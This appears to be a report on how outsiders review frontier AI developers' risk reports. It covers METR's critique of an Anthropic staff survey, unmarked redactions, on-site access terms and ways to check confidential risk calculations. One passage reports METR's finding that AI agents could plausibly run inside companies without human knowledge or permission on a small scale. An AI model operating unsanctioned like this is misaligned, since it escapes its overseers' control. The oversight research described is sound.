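METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research and development. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff because its tests had become too easy. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

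Three participants initially answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five, then reported that no participant believed the AI model met the threshold. While corresponding with the company, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The report should have said that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

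METR treated this miscount as a significant issue in its original review. The updated review leaves it out because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. It also drops a minor complaint that Anthropic had omitted the word "modest" from its description of the question.

METR's other objections apply to both versions. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as fifteen who put it at 45%, even though those two results would justify very different decisions. METR suggested adding an option for a chance under 1%, or letting people write any percentage. It also pointed out that Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, and that the survey's title and headings might have biased staff towards low answers. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations,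 so it couldn't judge for itself how much pressure the five had felt.

The report had no marked redactions for METR to assess. It relied on evidence that Anthropic had summarised but not published, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. One of those summaries contained the miscount. As with an omission under SB 53, readers could not tell from the public text that they should ask for the individual answers.

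METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. If Anthropic had written only that an independent reviewer agreed with its rating, the statement would have been true but misleading. A standard should require reviewers to answer separately whether the conclusion is right and whether the developer's record supports it.

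### Four companies and some unmarked omissions

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable in-house AI model, including the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers, and shared non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could start running inside a company without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make such an operation highly robust.

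METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

At the top of the Frontier Risk Report, METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text says so. A footnote explains that the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and that METR marked a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims, and the text doesn't show where. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* later drew attention to these unmarked removals. Every redaction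 in Anthropic's sabotage report has a footnote, so readers can count them, but readers of the Frontier Risk Report have to rely on METR's judgement that the unmarked removals didn't matter.

A company could also leave the project silently before approving any disclosures, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected what it wrote. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

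METR did its own testing rather than only reviewing other people's arguments. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it used six sets of standard tests, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, along with information from the companies and public evidence. Its estimate was independent, but the companies had no comparable figure of their own.

### When the redactions covered most of the evidence

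In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was much of the reason.

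Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

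Anthropic's reason is serious, but the estimate of a doubling matters to policy, and the public can do little to test it. METR itself wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same data might have reached a different figure. Without the data, outsiders cannot tell how different. The table at least shows readers how much they are missing. For a risk model, the equivalent would be a list of every input, showing which ones the reviewer saw and which the public can see.

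| METR's work | Non-public material | What METR did |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, summer 2025 | Unredacted report, checklist answers, one interview | Judged the argument |
| Sabotage report, Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, more than two dozen answers | Judged the argument, partly from its own test results |
| Automated research section | Survey questions, summaries of the follow-up | Judged the argument, and traced one claim far enough to find an error |
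| Frontier Risk Report | Four companies' in-house AI models and information | Made its own estimate |
| Acceleration study | Internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, staff interviews | Made its own estimate, largely from the developer's data |

The reviews of Anthropic's reports include no recomputation, partly because "very low" is a judgement that no formula produced, which left little to recompute. If developers start to publish numbers, reviewers will need to recompute them as well as judge the argument. In the ransomware example, a reviewer could find every assumption reasonable and still not notice that the program had used an old value for the number of attempts.

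### Working inside the company

A reviewer who works at the developer's offices can ask for another file as soon as they have a question about the last one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes two early attempts at this kind of review. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its internal monitoring. That summer, METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI.

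The investigators who visited OpenAI had planned two days on site but needed six, partly because early drafts of their report revealed gaps in the data. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million message board entries, far more than they could read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 in model usage fees. A risk calculation is much smaller, but its inputs are based on usage logs and test transcripts that are also large.

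*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes terms that the two sides should settle before the work starts:

- Reviewers get the same access as the developer's own risk assessment staff or senior alignment researchers. The developer grants further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it tells the reviewers.
- Reviewers use company laptops, take no copies away and accept logging of what they open.
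- Reviewers control the text of their reports. The developer can remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely embarrasses it.
- Reviewers state whether any removal affects their conclusions, and publish a detailed report at least every three months.

Working on site has drawbacks that these terms don't remove. If the company's lawyers inspect a reviewer's notes before the notes leave the building, they may learn which line of inquiry worries the reviewer. Employees may watch what they say, or move sensitive conversations to channels the reviewer can't see. A court can also demand a reviewer's written work. The paper cites the bank Capital One, which a US court ordered to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer's lawyers might therefore prefer that a candid finding not be written down.

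An exit clause, which lets the developer stop publication, would make companies more willing to take part, but it would also let them suppress the reviews that matter most. The paper's preferred outcome is a guarantee that developers can't block findings.

Anthropic has accepted much of this. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Under the terms described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of an AI model's architecture. METR can explain in general terms what Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removals. The November study doesn't test these terms. An Anthropic co-founder said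 publicly that work on it had begun well before the new arrangement and was separate from it. The first report under the new terms will show whether Anthropic redacts less.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

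Reviewers with this kind of access could check a risk model thoroughly, but nobody has yet asked them to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* focuses on how companies monitor and restrict the AI agents they use in-house, and whether those agents behave as intended. Its list of documents to request includes test transcripts, incident logs and unredacted reports, but not the files behind a risk calculation. A standard should add the calculation package to that list.

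### Rerunning a calculation without releasing its inputs

Suppose the developer in the voice fraud example used the median of its five experts' answers, reported an expected loss of €4.0 million, and promised the experts never to release their answers. A reviewer can still check that figure, but whom the public has to trust depends on how the reviewer checks it.

**A supervised run** is the simplest method. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how a federal court in California handles source code in patent cases. The other side's experts read the code on a secured computer at the office of the owner's lawyers, can't take copies, and sign a log for each inspection. For the fraud estimate, the developer would load the frozen version onto a computer with no network connection. The reviewer would confirm the hash, read the code, run it, and compare the total and intermediate results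 with the reported ones.

The reviewer should also run the program on invented inputs to find out how it combines the five success rates. If all five are 10%, the loss should be €8.0 million whichever rule the program uses. If four are 2% and the fifth is 52%, a program that takes the mean will report €9.6 million, and one that takes the median will report €1.6 million. If the result was pasted in, the total will be the same every time. These tests use no confidential data, so if the code isn't secret, the reviewer can run them off-site and use the visit to check the real inputs.

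A supervised run fails if the reviewer cannot run anything. European Central Bank inspectors, for example, get read-only access to a bank's systems, which lets them trace a figure but not recompute it. The developer also controls the computer, so a dishonest developer could show the reviewer one program and run another. The reviewer can reduce this risk by bringing a clean machine and having the developer load the files onto it.

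In **certification**, a specialist checks a developer's results on the public's behalf. The French agency cascad does this for research on confidential data, such as tax records that only approved researchers may use. *Certify Reproducibility with Confidential Data* (Pérignon et al., 2019) describes the process. A cascad reviewer gets permission to use the same data in a secure environment, runs the researcher's code there, and compares the output with the tables in the paper. The agency then issues a certificate, so readers who never see the data still learn that someone other than the researcher obtained the results from it.

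Such a check is useful even when teams are honest. *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (2024) describes how the founders of cascad and several colleagues reran the code of 168 research teams that had answered the same questions with the same trading data. They got exactly the same answer only 52% of the time, and found that researchers were overconfident about their own code. Academics who know that others will examine their work may be more careful than a company's staff in the week before a release, so the rate for risk models could easily be lower.

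For the fraud estimate, a certificate might read: "We ran the developer's files on 3 May 2027 and obtained €4.0 million, using the median of five answers." The certificate would not cover the accuracy of the five answers. A certifier's independence depends on who pays it. It would also need new secrecy agreements, and perhaps security clearances, before it could review a biological scenario.

**A secure enclave** is a sealed part of a computer chip, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read what is inside. The developer and the reviewer first agree on a program and inspect its code. The developer then loads the program into the enclave, and the chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which program is running. Once the reviewer has checked the attestation, the developer sends in its encrypted inputs, and only the agreed result comes out.

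An enclave lets both sides keep their data secret. A government reviewer might have a classified estimate of how many attempts fraudsters make each year. The enclave could combine that number with the developer's confidential success rate and reveal only whether the loss exceeds €5 million. The messaging service Signal already uses enclaves on a large scale to find out which of a user's contacts have accounts without reading the address book. A risk calculation is small enough that the extra computation hardly matters.

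However, the answers can reveal the inputs. Suppose the reviewer may change the number of attempts and run the program again, and the enclave outputs only "over" or "not over". If the output changes just above 250 attempts, the reviewer knows that the success rate is 5%, because 250 × 5% × €0.4 million is €5 million. Each run can halve the range of possible rates, so ten runs narrow it about a thousandfold. The two sides therefore have to agree on the number of runs in advance.

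Enclaves also have flaws. In *Foreshadow* (2018), Van Bulck and colleagues extracted secrets from Intel's enclaves, including the keys that sign attestations, which would have let an attacker forge attestations. Intel issued fixes, but a company that owns the machine has more opportunity than anyone to attack it, so a neutral host should run the enclave. Enclaves also don't check whether their inputs are true, so a reviewer who sees only the result can't tell that an expert's input was a guess.

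Hashes keep a developer from changing the inputs unnoticed between the decision and the check, though checking a hash does not rerun the analysis. METR identifies the texts it reviewed by date, such as 11 February or 3 March. If the developer published a hash of each text on that date, anyone who later received a copy could confirm that it was the one METR had read.

A hash of a short value needs extra protection. A success rate recorded to a tenth of a percent can take only 1,001 values between 0% and 100%, so an outsider could hash all of them and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string, called a salt, to the value before hashing it, and keeps the salt with the file. The developer can also salt and hash each entry of the assumption register separately and publish the list of hashes at release. If a reviewer later needs the entry on phone checks in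 the invoice fraud example, the developer hands over that entry and its salt, and the reviewer can confirm that nobody has altered the entry since release without seeing the others.

A developer can get around this check by publishing several lists. It might hash one version that uses the mean and another that uses the median, then reveal whichever version passes the threshold. To prevent this, the developer should have to deposit a single numbered list with a regulator or auditor before release. Even then, the list would omit any assumption the developer never wrote down.

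These methods cover one another's gaps fairly well when used together. A hash shows whether the files have changed, a supervised run or a certifier checks the calculation, and an enclave is worth the trouble mainly when the reviewer also has confidential information to protect.

### Independence, competence and money

According to Scripps News, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews. But AI companies give it free access to their AI models, which it also uses for its research, and it could lose that access if it displeased them. METR has, to its credit, published remarks about protecting its relationships, which suggest that this pressure is real. A reviewer that took fees would face stronger pressure.

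Other reviewers have less freedom to publish. UA.News reports that Anthropic is setting up three levels of outside assessment, with METR so far the only organisation at the top. At the lowest level, SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and others carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Assessors at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. When a company says it has "worked with" an assessor, the level matters, because a low-level assessor's silence could mean either that it found nothing or that the company refused permission to publish.

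Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that they should disclose other conflicts, should never receive payments that depend on their findings, and might have to wait before joining the developer or one of its rivals. Senior US bank examiners face a similar one-year wait. The paper favours disclosure over a blanket ban, which would shrink an already small pool of experts. Disclosure seems the workable choice for both expert panels and reviewers, as long as it is public.

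A review's independence also depends on whether the developer's staff feel free to talk to reviewers. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026), a repost of a CNBC article, reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the dismissed employees says that former colleagues are now afraid to engage with third parties. A standard could require the developer to give staff written permission to answer a reviewer's questions within the agreed scope.

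Outside reviews also depend on someone deciding to hold them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request an outside review of its risk reports. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it had not done so for the August 2026 edition. If companies decide when to invite reviewers, they may choose times when they expect good news. A fixed schedule, or a rule requiring a review whenever a risk rating changes, would remove that choice.

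Finding reviewers with the right expertise is harder than finding independent ones. METR said it lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to examine Anthropic's claim that AI research is the field where automation will become dangerous first, and it did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. A review also needs enough people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell's firm sells security services, so he has an interest in more auditing, but the volume of material in the OpenAI visit supports his point.

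Six people can still check one risk model properly if they divide the work. A statistician can rerun the voice fraud calculation in an afternoon. A fraud investigator should read the experts' reasons, and a specialist in testing AI models should repeat the tests that the experts saw. The reviewers should state who checked each part and list the parts that nobody was qualified to check.
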